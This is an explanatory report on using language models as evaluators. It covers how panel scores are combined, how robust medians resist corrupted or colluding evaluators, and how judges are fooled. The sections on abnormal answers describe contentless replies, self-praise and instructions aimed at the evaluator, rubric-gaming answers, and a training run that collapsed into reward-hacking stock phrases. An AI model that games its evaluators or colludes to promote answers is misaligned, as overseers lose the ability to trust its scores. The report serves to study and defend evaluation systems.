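Successive versions of Claude Sonnet moved in opposite directions, so a developer can't predict the next change from the last. All the models ran on one hosting platform, whose software may have caused some of the shifts.

A simple check is to keep a fixed set of answers, score them with both versions of the evaluator, and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. With 20 essays, this caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The check doesn't require human scores, but correcting the shift does. Recalibrating the newer Sonnet on 100 human-scored essays removed the 133-point drop on average, with a typical error of about 7 points.

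The developer should save the old scores, because the old model may disappear. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

The pass mark also needs rechecking when new workers are added, since their mistakes may be harder to spot. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, though it decided slightly fewer cases. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, when many of the results had changed, and the error rates stayed within the limits. Both tests used ordinary answers, so their error rates don't cover a hostile worker that learns the pass mark and keeps revising its proposal until it passes.

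## How should the scores of several evaluators be combined?

The simplest method is to average the scores. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues scored answers with a panel of smaller, cheaper models, and the panel did as well as or better than a single large evaluator.

Averaging works because unrelated errors partly cancel. If nine evaluators' scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 3/√9, or 1 point. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if all nine evaluators score an answer 3 points too low, the average is also 3 points too low.

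A panel's average score can also be less accurate than its best evaluator's score. Suppose one evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and two others' have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the errors are independent, the error of their average score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9 + 9)/3, or about 1.5 points, so the developer would do better to use the best evaluator alone.

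### How many independent evaluators is a panel worth?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine cancels less error than nine independent evaluators would. Suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation g. The variance of the average of N scores is

(1/N²) × (Nσ² + N(N − 1)gσ²) = σ²(1 + (N − 1)g)/N

The term Nσ² comes from the evaluators' individual errors, and the term containing g comes from the overlap between each pair. An average of M independent evaluators would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the *effective panel size*:

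M = N / (1 + (N − 1)g)

Nine evaluators with g = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of their average would be 2.2 points instead of 1. Adding evaluators soon stops helping, because M can never exceed 1/g:

| Correlation of errors | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 30 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
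| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Measurements on real panels fall in the middle of this range. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine evaluators, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent evaluators. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, the errors of 21 combinations of model and prompt had a correlation of 0.36, so the combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent evaluators.

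In the nine-evaluator panel, all nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. Because their errors were correlated, a unanimous verdict was right at least 85% of the time (290 out of 341), which is useful but far from the near-certainty we would expect from nine independent votes.

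Correlated errors also affect statistical tests. If ten evaluators each judge 100 pairs of answers, a developer has 1,000 votes but far fewer independent observations. With a correlation of 0.21, treating the votes as independent would make a confidence interval about 1.7 times too narrow. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends treating each pair as one observation instead.

Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, evaluators' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, nine evaluators would be equivalent to 1.7 independent evaluators at the higher correlation and 2.4 at the lower one. Adding a new prompt for the same model therefore helps less than adding a model from a new family. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training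 seeds.

A panel with a small effective size can still be useful. The 21 evaluators in *SynthAVE* together outperformed each individual evaluator. But a developer who wants less random error should usually stop at a few varied evaluators. At the correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, going from three evaluators to nine triples the cost but raises the effective size only from 1.7 to 2.2.

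### Three alternatives to the mean

A larger panel has another benefit, which is that it can outvote more faulty or hostile members. The mean doesn't make good use of this, because every score moves it in proportion to how extreme the score is. Statisticians have developed several rules that limit the influence of extreme values:

- The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the score vectors, those farthest from the average, and averages the rest. The developer has to guess how many evaluators are faulty. If the share is too small, false vectors remain, and if it is too large, the rule throws away honest ones.
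- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the ordinary median on each criterion separately.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors. DecentLLMs uses this rule.

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/N, since one sufficiently extreme vector is enough. For both medians it is about half, so a panel of three can withstand one corrupted member, a panel of nine can withstand four, and a panel of 15 can withstand seven.

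For example, suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 on each of two criteria. Three honest evaluators give it (2.3, 2.5), (2.5, 2.7) and (2.7, 2.3), which average (2.5, 2.5). A corrupted evaluator gives it (0, 5).

| Rule | Result | Distance from (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.875, 3.125) | 0.88 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.4, 2.6) | 0.14 |
| Geometric median | (2.4, 2.6) | 0.14 |

The two medians agree here, and both are much closer to the truth than the mean.

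The coordinate-wise median can limit the effect of a false score without detecting it. Here the 0 is the lowest of four numbers, and replacing it with 2 would give the same median. Yet the same false vector is the standard argument against the coordinate-wise median. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) uses it to argue that a rule that handles one criterion at a time can't detect that anything is wrong, since 0 and 5 are both possible scores.

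The coordinate-wise median fails when false scores form a majority on one criterion. Suppose one honest evaluator gives (2.5, 2.5) and two corrupted ones give (0, 0) and (0, 5). Two of the three scores on the first criterion are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 2.5), an error of 2.5. The geometric median is (1.44, 2.5), an error of only 1.06, because the two false vectors err in opposite directions on the second criterion. Neither rule has any guarantee when most evaluators are corrupted, but the geometric median is more accurate in this example.

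An advantage of the coordinate-wise median is that stretching one criterion's scale stretches only that criterion's combined score. The geometric median uses distances across all the criteria, so a criterion with widely spread scores has more influence on which score vectors count as far away.

### Calculating the geometric median

No simple formula gives the geometric median for two or more criteria, but a procedure called Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it by repeated averaging:

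1. Start from the mean of the score vectors.
2. Measure each vector's distance from the current point.
3. Give each vector a weight of 1 divided by that distance.
4. Move to the weighted average of the vectors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point hardly moves.

If the current point equals one of the vectors, the distance is zero and the weight would be infinite, so the program replaces very small distances with a small fixed number.

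In the example with four evaluators, the algorithm starts at (1.875, 3.125). The false vector is 2.65 away from this point, and the honest ones are 0.76, 0.76 and 1.17 away, so the false vector's share of the total weight falls from 25% to about 10%. The point then moves to (2.23, 2.77). The next two rounds move it to (2.37, 2.63) and (2.39, 2.61), close to the final answer of (2.4, 2.6).

Jo runs this procedure for at most 1,000 rounds per proposal. With a handful of evaluators and criteria, it takes microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time the models take to produce the scores.

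### RoPoLL

RoPoLL is a panel of evaluators that uses the geometric median in place of the mean. Acharya and colleagues analyze it with a *contamination model*, a standard tool for studying data that contain some arbitrary errors:

scores from evaluator i ~ (1 − α_i)P_i + α_i Q_i

Evaluator i works properly with probability 1 − α_i, in which case its scores come from P_i, a distribution centered on the true scores. It fails with probability α_i, and its scores then come from Q_i, which can be any distribution. The average failure rate across the panel, α, must be below one half.

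The requirement that working evaluators be right on average is hard to meet. In the paper's data on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored from 1 to 5, three Claude models scored truthfulness 0.70 to 0.80 points below the reference on average, while Gemma 4B scored it 0.52 points above. A panel of the three Claude models would be too severe under any of these rules, because all three share the bias. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so some of the difference may be due to GPT-4's leniency.

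The main theorem limits the distance between the geometric median m and the true score vector t. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2),

‖m − t‖ ≤ (1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) × ρ

where ρ = σ(C√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c)). Here d is the number of criteria, σ describes the size of a working evaluator's random errors, C and c are constants, and β is a safety margin that the analyst chooses. In words, if a large enough majority of the score vectors lie within a distance ρ of the truth, the geometric median can't be much farther away than ρ, wherever the other vectors are. The multiplier in front of ρ is 1.1 when α + β is 0.3 and 3.6 when it is 0.49, and it grows without limit as α + β approaches one half.

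The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for panels of realistic size. With β = 0.2, its conclusion holds with a probability of at least 6% for three evaluators and 16% for nine, and raising that minimum to 95% takes 150 evaluators. A version for correlated evaluators is even weaker, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no useful probability for a panel of three.

The limit is also loose, and the range of the scoring scale often gives a tighter one. For five criteria, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the constants from the proof give a limit of about 14σ. Two score vectors on a 0-to-4 scale can be at most 8.9 apart, so the theorem's limit is tighter only when σ is below about 0.63 points.

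The limit also does not shrink as the panel grows. Acharya and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, but according to the workshop paper, an earlier bound of that form is incorrect. A further theorem shows that if a fixed share α of the evaluators may be corrupted, no rule can guarantee an error much below σα/(1 − α), however many evaluators there are. This is because the false scores can make two different true scores produce identical data.

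### Testing the geometric median against the mean

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Acharya and colleagues used 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters and formed four panels of three from them. The models scored 1,000 answers from HelpSteer 2 on five criteria, 1,000 from UltraFeedback on four, and a set of multilingual preferences from HelpSteer 3. The HelpSteer labels came from people. The workshop paper uses 100 HelpSteer 3 samples, while the longer version lists 2,017.

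The paper first counts natural failures, in which the program couldn't read a model's reply and recorded zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and almost never on UltraFeedback. The paper also reports a 33% failure rate on HelpSteer 3 for the smallest model, Gemma 4B, but its chart shows no open-weight model above 16%. A wider pool that included three Claude models had an average of 6.0% and a maximum of 33%, so the 33% probably belongs to one of the Claude models.

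They then replaced a random share of the score vectors, from 0 to 50%, with false ones:

| Corruption | False score vector | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every criterion | Nearly equal |
| Inverted | High where the true score is low, and the reverse | Nearly equal |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score on each criterion, at random | Mean is worse |
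| Far outside the scale | At least partly random, often enormous numbers | Mean is up to 540 times worse |

The paper's most dramatic figures come from the type of corruption in the last row. When 40% of the vectors on HelpSteer 2 were corrupted in this way, the root-mean-square error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. Errors this large make both results useless on a scale from 0 to 4. A program that rejected any score outside the scale would remove nearly all of this corruption before the scores were combined.

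The random extremes are a fairer test because they are harder to spot. With 30% corruption on HelpSteer 2, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on this type of corruption but matched it on the others. With three evaluators and a 30% corruption rate, two or more are corrupted in about 22% of cases. The geometric median's advantage may come largely from those cases, as in the example with (0, 0) and (0, 5).

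The paper also says that this panel beat Mistral-Large-3, a model with 675 billion parameters, which had an error of 1.55. But the experiment corrupted 30% of the large model's scores too, and a single evaluator has no other scores to outweigh the false ones. The comparison shows that a panel helps when evaluators fail often, but not that three small models score better than a large one that works properly.

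The two rules differed by at most about 0.3 points for zeros and inverted scores. Zeros lower the average whenever the true score is above zero, so Acharya and colleagues can't be right that both corruptions roughly preserve it. A system can leave out unreadable replies instead of recording them as zeros.

The mean is the most accurate rule when no scores are corrupted, but the geometric median's error was typically only 0.9% higher, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better in a control test that replaced some scores with the true score plus random noise. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the evaluators' real scores must have been less accurate than the replacements, or wrong in the same direction as each other.

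The paper recommends panels of three because the error fell sharply from one evaluator to three but hardly at all with a fourth. It also supports this choice with the effective panel size, but calculates that from the correlation between evaluators' *scores*, which averaged 0.49 on both HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. The formula needs the correlation between their *errors*. Perfect evaluators would give identical scores, so their correlation would be 1 and the formula would wrongly treat them as sharing all their errors. The paper's second measure avoids this problem because it is based on whether evaluators score close to the reference on the same answers. Its correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 make three evaluators worth about 1.5 independent ones.

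### Can one evaluator really ruin an average?

Acharya and colleagues claim that the mean has "unbounded bias" if even one evaluator can be corrupted, however large the panel. In their proof, they place one false vector far enough away to shift the mean by any chosen amount, and they move it farther out as the panel grows.

This doesn't apply to scores on a fixed scale. If a program clips every score to between 0 and K, changing one evaluator's score moves the mean by at most K/N on each criterion. In DecentLLMs, with nine evaluators and a maximum of 20, the limit is 2.2 points per criterion, or 11.1 points on the total out of 100. With 30 evaluators it would be 0.7 points per criterion, so a larger panel helps against a single corrupted member. The paper assumes that true scores lie between 0 and K, and according to an appendix, the program that reads the replies keeps scores in this range.

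A weaker version of the claim is still true. If f of the N evaluators are corrupted, they can shift the mean by up to fK/N, where K is the width of the scale. A corrupted third of the panel can therefore shift the mean by up to a third of the scale, whether the panel has nine members or 900.

Even a bounded shift can be large enough to change the ranking. In Jo's example with ten answers, the best answer scored only 5.2 points above the highest-ranked wrong one, so a shift of 11.1 points could easily reverse their order.

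### DecentLLMs with colluding evaluators

Jo used the scores from that example to test how many dishonest evaluators the geometric median could withstand. Jo kept the eight honest evaluators and added up to seven colluders, who gave 100 to the hostile worker's answer and 0 to every other answer. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six colluders, but chose the hostile worker's answer with seven.

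We can calculate the results of two simpler rules from the published totals. The honest evaluators gave worker 7's correct answer a total of 710 points and worker 9's hostile answer 181. Each colluder adds 100 points to the hostile answer and none to the correct one.

| Colluders | Mean, worker 7 | Mean, worker 9 | Median, worker 7 | Median, worker 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 84 | 34 |
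| 3 | 64.5 | 43.7 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 82 | 38 |
| 6 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 74 | 38.5 |
| 7 | 47.3 | 58.7 | 66 | 39 |

The mean would have failed with six colluders, one fewer than it took for the geometric median to fail. The ordinary median of the totals would still have worked with seven, when workers 7 and 6, both correct, tie at 66. With seven colluders among 15 evaluators, an honest worker's median total is the lowest score from any honest evaluator, while the hostile answer's is the highest score from any honest evaluator, which was only 39.

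Jo attributes the failure with seven colluders to the geometric median's theoretical limit, which is given in the description of the test as six colluders out of 15. But seven out of 15 is still a minority, and elsewhere the same paper gives the limit as ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, which is seven for n = 15.

A more likely explanation is that the honest evaluators disagreed about individual criteria. Every vector pulls the geometric median toward itself with the same strength, however far away it is. Seven identical false vectors therefore pull with a combined strength of 7, while eight honest vectors reach 8 only if they all lie in the same direction. If one evaluator takes marks off for facts and another for logic, their pulls partly cancel. If each honest vector contributes only 0.85 of its strength in the common direction, the total is 6.8, which is less than 7, so the geometric median is exactly the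 false vector.

This can't happen with totals, because all the honest evaluators' totals lie on the same side of the colluders' score. We can't tell from the published totals whether the individual scores differed enough to cause the failure. Still, a system that ranks proposals only by their totals may do better to add up each evaluator's scores and then take the ordinary median of those sums. That rule needs testing on more than one question. A system that also applies a gate to one criterion can calculate the median for that criterion separately.

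### A small error can still change the winner

The colluders in Jo's test made their task harder than necessary by promoting an obviously bad answer. If a single colluder joined the same eight honest evaluators and gave 100 to worker 8's plausible wrong answer and 0 to every other answer, the wrong answer would win under both the mean and the ordinary median. It would beat worker 7's answer by 82.6 to 78.9 under the mean and by 85 to 84 under the median.

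Neither median has broken down in the statistical sense, which would mean that false scores could push it arbitrarily far. When the colluder joins, worker 7's median falls only from 90 to 84, and worker 8's rises only from 83.5 to 85. But choosing the best proposal depends on small differences between combined scores. If each combined score may be wrong by up to E points, the order of two proposals is certain only when their scores differ by more than 2E. In Jo's example the gap is 5.2 points, so each error would have to be below 2.6 for the order to be certain.

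For the same reason, a rule with smaller errors won't always choose better answers. If two proposals deserve 80 and 78, scores of 79 and 79.5 are nearly right but put the wrong one first. Acharya and colleagues report only the size of the errors, so their experiments don't show how often the geometric median would change which answer wins, or whether the new winner would be better.

A developer can test how well each rule resists collusion by taking questions with known answers, adding evaluators that collude to promote the highest-scoring wrong answer, and counting how often each rule still chooses a correct one. When the correct answers aren't known, a system can still measure how fragile a result is by removing each evaluator in turn and recalculating the winner. If the winner changes, the decision depends on a single evaluator, and the system could collect more scores or pass the question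 to a person.

### Should evaluators discuss their scores?

All of these rules assume that evaluators score separately, but some systems have them exchange arguments first. In CourtEval, which is modeled on a trial, one model gives a score, a second challenges it as a prosecutor would, a third defends it, and the first then decides on a final score. In D3, advocates argue for competing answers before a judge, and a jury can also take part. Other systems show each evaluator the others' scores and let it revise its own.

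Discussion can correct an error when one evaluator has noticed something that the others can check. Suppose nine evaluators score an answer that gives the Moon's cycle of phases as 27.3 days. Three notice the error and give the answer 5 out of 20 for accuracy, while the other six miss it and give 17. If they score separately, the median is 17, so the error goes unpenalized. If one of the three explains the difference between the Moon's orbit and its phases, the other six might lower their scores.

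The same discussion could instead lead the three evaluators to raise their scores to 17 because they are outnumbered. The panel would then agree on a wrong score, and the disagreement, which was the only sign that the answer needed another look, would be gone. The outcome depends on whether evaluators respond to the content of an argument or to the number and confidence of those who disagree.

Agreement after a discussion is poor evidence that the discussion made the scores more accurate. Suppose nine evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.3 before a discussion, and a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.8 afterwards. The typical gap between evaluators shrinks by about two thirds, so they appear to have reached a much firmer conclusion. But the standard deviation of the error in their average score falls only from 1.84 points to 1.81.

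Jo suggests debate as a way to reduce the variation between honest evaluators' scores, since widely scattered scores make the geometric median easier to manipulate. This could help if debate brings honest scores closer to the truth. But a colluder that controls only its own scores under separate scoring can try to persuade honest evaluators to change theirs in a debate. Once a majority of evaluators give distorted scores, no median can correct the result. Acharya and colleagues exclude debating panels from their analysis for the related reason that discussion is meant to make the evaluators' scores depend on one another.

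In tests by Lee, Yun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol agents using CP-WBFT abandoned many correct answers after exchanging answers with hostile agents. Because the agents were revising answers rather than scores, the result may not apply to a panel of evaluators.

The trial format reduces the pressure to conform, because the prosecutor has to object even when the other models find no fault. But it also requires the defender to argue for an answer even when it is bad, and a fluent defense may convince the model that decides. When that model alone sets the final score, as in CourtEval, the system loses the protection of a panel. Several separate trials, each decided by a different model, would restore some of that protection but require more computation.

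A sensible compromise is to have all the evaluators score separately and save those scores before any discussion. The system can then limit discussion to proposals on which they disagree widely, and require each evaluator to name the claim that made it change a score. Comparing the scores before and after with gold labels would show how many errors the discussion corrected and how many it introduced. If it introduces about as many errors as it corrects, the extra calls would be better used on an evaluator from a different model family.

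## What happens when an answer is abnormal or written to deceive?

Robust averages protect a system from a few bad evaluators, but they help much less when every evaluator is sound and the answer itself causes the scoring mistake. Such answers range from blank replies to polished text that meets every criterion but is still useless.

In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on the security of evaluators and reviewed 45 in detail. They conclude that evaluators have significant vulnerabilities. The reviewed works cover attacks on evaluators and the use of evaluators to carry out or detect attacks. The selection isn't representative, because the reviewers mostly took papers from highly ranked journals and conferences, and accepted a preprint only if one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations. The review is therefore better evidence that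 these weaknesses exist than of how often they cause errors.

### Empty and irrelevant text

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many evaluators accept a blank answer, which should be the easiest kind to reject. Each evaluator received a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and had to judge whether the response matched the reference. The researchers used ten responses without any content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six short stock phrases that typically introduce a solution. Every "yes" verdict was therefore a false accept.

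| Evaluator | General questions | Grade-school math | High-school math | Average of five sets | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
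| o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The last column gives the rate for the most successful response on the question set where it worked best.

Testing on ordinary answers would not have exposed this weakness. On 500 such answers, Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human verdicts, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.90. Ordinary answers are hardly ever blank, so an evaluator can grade them well and still accept an answer that is only a punctuation mark.

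Larger models weren't reliably safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest false-accept rate, but its kappa with human verdicts was only 0.10, which is barely better than chance agreement. The false-accept rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

A grading study from January 2026 points the other way. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested Qwen2.5-72B on short answers to school science questions. The prompt contained the question, a reference answer and five possible labels: correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant, and outside the subject. The researchers replaced the students' answers with fixed texts of three kinds. Some were empty of content, some tried to persuade the evaluator, and some imitated the format of a grading result. The evaluator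 gave over 90% of the inputs in every group one of the three failing labels. (The paper describes 1,000 examples per group, but the caption of its chart gives 500.)

The most successful of the texts described in detail was a single word with no content. The evaluator marked it correct 4.6% of the time and partially correct another 5.0%. In one of these cases, its feedback praised the student for correctly explaining why two solutions had the same mass. The student's answer contained no explanation, so the evaluator had apparently made one up from the reference answer.

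The model rejected these texts but was not a good grader of ordinary answers. Using the same five labels, it matched the human label on only 57% of them (kappa 0.34), and it often gave partial credit to answers that people had marked irrelevant. An off-topic answer may be harder to reject than one word repeated across every question because it still uses scientific words in full sentences.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

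The disagreement is sharper than the averages show, because both studies tried essentially the same word on the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues found that the model accepted the word on 69 to 91% of questions, depending on the question set. Deng and colleagues found that it gave the word full marks 4.6% of the time. Both prompts included a reference answer, so neither the model nor a missing reference can explain the gap.

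The set of labels is a more likely cause. Deng and colleagues gave the evaluator two labels for text that doesn't address the question, while Zhao and colleagues allowed only yes or no. Labels such as "irrelevant" may prompt the model to check whether the student has answered at all. But Deng and colleagues report their attack results only for five labels, so this explanation is untested. The short justification their prompt requires is unlikely to have helped, because the evaluator writes it after the label.

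The type of question matters too. Claude 4 Sonnet's false-accept rate was 0.7% on general questions and 28.2% on olympiad-level mathematics. But Qwen2.5-72B accepted about half the contentless responses even on its best question set, so subject probably doesn't fully explain the false accepts.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reference and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school math. With the question present, the model may have checked whether the reference answered it and then credited the response with the result. The invented explanation about the two solutions looks like the same mistake. However, the science-grading prompt also included the question and had a low false-accept rate, so the question's presence doesn't explain the difference between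 the studies.

Testing both prompts on the same questions and the same responses with no content, using different sets of labels, would settle much of this. Newer models also need testing, since the evaluators in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

### Visible corruption

Obvious damage to an answer usually lowers its score. For example, the planted answer came last in Jo's test of DecentLLMs. The main risk is that an evaluator will also reject valid answers with harmless flaws.

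Deng and colleagues altered real student answers to measure how abnormal text affects an evaluator. Typing errors, scanning errors and extra words reduced the evaluator's agreement with the original human labels, and automatic synonym substitution reduced it most. Hyphens, unusual characters and paraphrases made little difference.

Flaws in the test caused some of the lost agreement. In one example, the software turned a correct statement that a motor would start into a statement about an alarm. The evaluator rightly rejected it, but this counted as an error because the human label was still "correct". In another, the substitutions scrambled the grammar of a correct answer about topaz, and the evaluator rejected it for naming quartz, a word that appeared nowhere in the answer. Evaluators can therefore invent mistakes in damaged answers, as well as explanations for empty ones.

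### Unsupported claims and text addressed to the evaluator

A writer can also try to earn marks by praising their own answer. Deng and colleagues tested a text that praised its own organization and claimed to deserve a high score. The evaluator rejected it 95.2% of the time. In most of the other cases, it gave partial credit, treating the praise as a student's comment on the work. The evaluator also rejected texts that instructed it to give a good grade, or that imitated a grading result, over 90% of the time.

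These cases were easy because the text contained nothing else. A hostile agent would more likely add a false claim of authority to a fluent wrong answer, which gives the evaluator something to credit. The science-grading study didn't test such answers. In the HALLMARK test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fabricated citations more often than this evaluator credited self-praise. Evaluators therefore seem to reject bare self-praise far more reliably than specific false claims they would have to look up.

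The instructions in the science-grading study were also fixed texts, and the researchers left testing attacks that automatically search for effective wording to future work. Al Masoud and colleagues review a 2024 attack that inserts text to make an evaluator choose the attacker's answer. A 90% rejection rate for fixed texts is weak evidence of how well an evaluator would resist an attacker who can adapt them.

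### Meeting the rubric but not its purpose

The hardest answers to catch are those that look good on every criterion in the rubric. A rubric is a short description of what makes an answer good, so it always leaves something out. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for answers to be helpful, factual and clear. An evaluator using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product, although the shop's policy allows only 30.

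In this example the rubric requires facts, but the evaluator fails to check them. A better evaluator, or a criterion requiring it to compare the reply with the policy, could fix this. In other cases the rubric doesn't cover the quality that the answer lacks, so even a perfect evaluator would give it full marks.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study these omissions in *Many Voices, One Reward*. One of their examples is a request to analyze the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, which nobody can do properly in one reply because there are thousands of them. A model asked to write a rubric in one go produced criteria such as listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy. Under that rubric, a few lines on each of several famous companies looked like a good answer, and a reply got no credit for saying that the full analysis was impossible.

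The proposed remedy is to have the model write criteria from five points of view: a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist. For the NASDAQ request, the combined rubric rewarded answers that stated the task was too large, set a narrower scope and avoided claims that readers couldn't check.

To test whether such rubrics are harder to exploit, Fu and colleagues took 400 prompts and had Qwen2.5-3B write a single-role and a multi-role rubric for each. For each rubric, GPT-4o wrote an answer meant to satisfy every criterion but be poor in ways the rubric didn't cover. It then rated the overall quality of each prompt's two answers from 0 to 10, without using the rubrics. If a rubric covers more of what matters, an answer that satisfies it should be better.

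The researchers present a chart as evidence that single-role rubrics are easier to exploit, but the design leaves room for doubt. The same model wrote and rated the answers, so it may have missed some of its own tricks. The researchers also don't mention checking that each answer really passed its rubric. An answer written for a longer rubric might score well for quality while failing several criteria, which is different from satisfying the rubric. And the experiment included no honest answers, so it can't show whether broader rubrics reject more valid ones.

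### A second check on high scores

Roy and colleagues measured exploitation more directly. For each criterion, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote 500 answers designed to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10. Without seeing the scores, Mistral Large 3 then judged whether each answer that received at least 7 deserved a high score. The "verified fool rate" is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 but failed this second check.

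The rubrics came from a method that extracts criteria from human preferences. The researchers then had a model rewrite criteria that were easy to exploit. A rewrite could, for example, state what not to reward, cap the score when something essential was missing, or replace an abstract quality with something observable. In one version, the researchers accepted a change only if it didn't reduce agreement among the evaluators on a set of development examples. In the other, they minimized the fool rate regardless of agreement.

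| Rubric | Verified fool rate | Agreement among evaluators | Accuracy at predicting human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired, agreement ignored | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The first repair removed over a fifth of the successful attacks with almost no loss of agreement or of accuracy on ordinary answers, but more than a third of the attempts still worked. Roy and colleagues call the fool rate a lower bound because a different attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

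A rubric can have a low fool rate without being good. Criteria from another method, Auto-Rubric, had a rate of only 29.7%, but on one dataset they applied to just 3% of the prompts, which left the attacker little to exploit. Precise criteria gave the attacker something specific to imitate. For instance, when a criterion asks for evidence, an answer can include something that only looks like evidence.

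The second check, the verifier, also makes mistakes. Three people labeled 42 answers that had scored at least 7, and by majority vote they judged that 23 deserved their scores and 19 did not. The verifier caught 16 of the 19, but it also flagged 6 of the 23 good answers, a false-reject rate of 26% (95% interval roughly 13 to 46%). Most of the wrongly flagged answers were technically correct but written in a suspicious style.

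If only 5 of 100 high-scoring answers didn't deserve their scores, the verifier would flag about 4 of them, along with about 25 good ones. A system that needs only one answer can reduce the harm from these false rejections by running the verifier on the top-ranked answer alone and moving to the next if the verifier rejects it. A false rejection then results in another call and a slightly lower-ranked answer.

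### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can retry can succeed with a trick that usually fails. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who sees the scores can improve the odds by keeping the changes that raised them.

Training a model on an evaluator's scores is this process at a large scale. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness to contentless responses when one of their training runs collapsed. Although nobody had designed an attack, the model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that introduced a solution and then stopped. This happened because the evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), repeated optimization also led to empty answers that the evaluator approved, while a hardened evaluator cut false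 accepts from an average of 655 per run to 42.

Training can also exploit omissions in the rubric, in which case the answers stay fluent. The medical models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covered more of the detailed criteria after training but gave less appropriate advice. The scores alone would show this as progress, so the system also needs a measure that the training doesn't optimize, such as a sample graded by people.

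Each worker in DecentLLMs submits only one proposal per question, which limits trial and error. But if hostile workers can read the scores on the system's blockchain, they can learn over many questions what the evaluators tend to overrate. Delaying the release of scores or occasionally changing some of the evaluators would make this harder.

### Checks before scoring and changes to the prompt

The simplest defense is an ordinary program that rejects blank answers and answers made only of punctuation. It would have stopped four of the ten responses that Zhao and colleagues used, but not the other six, which were stock phrases. It would not reject valid answers to questions that call for words or numbers.

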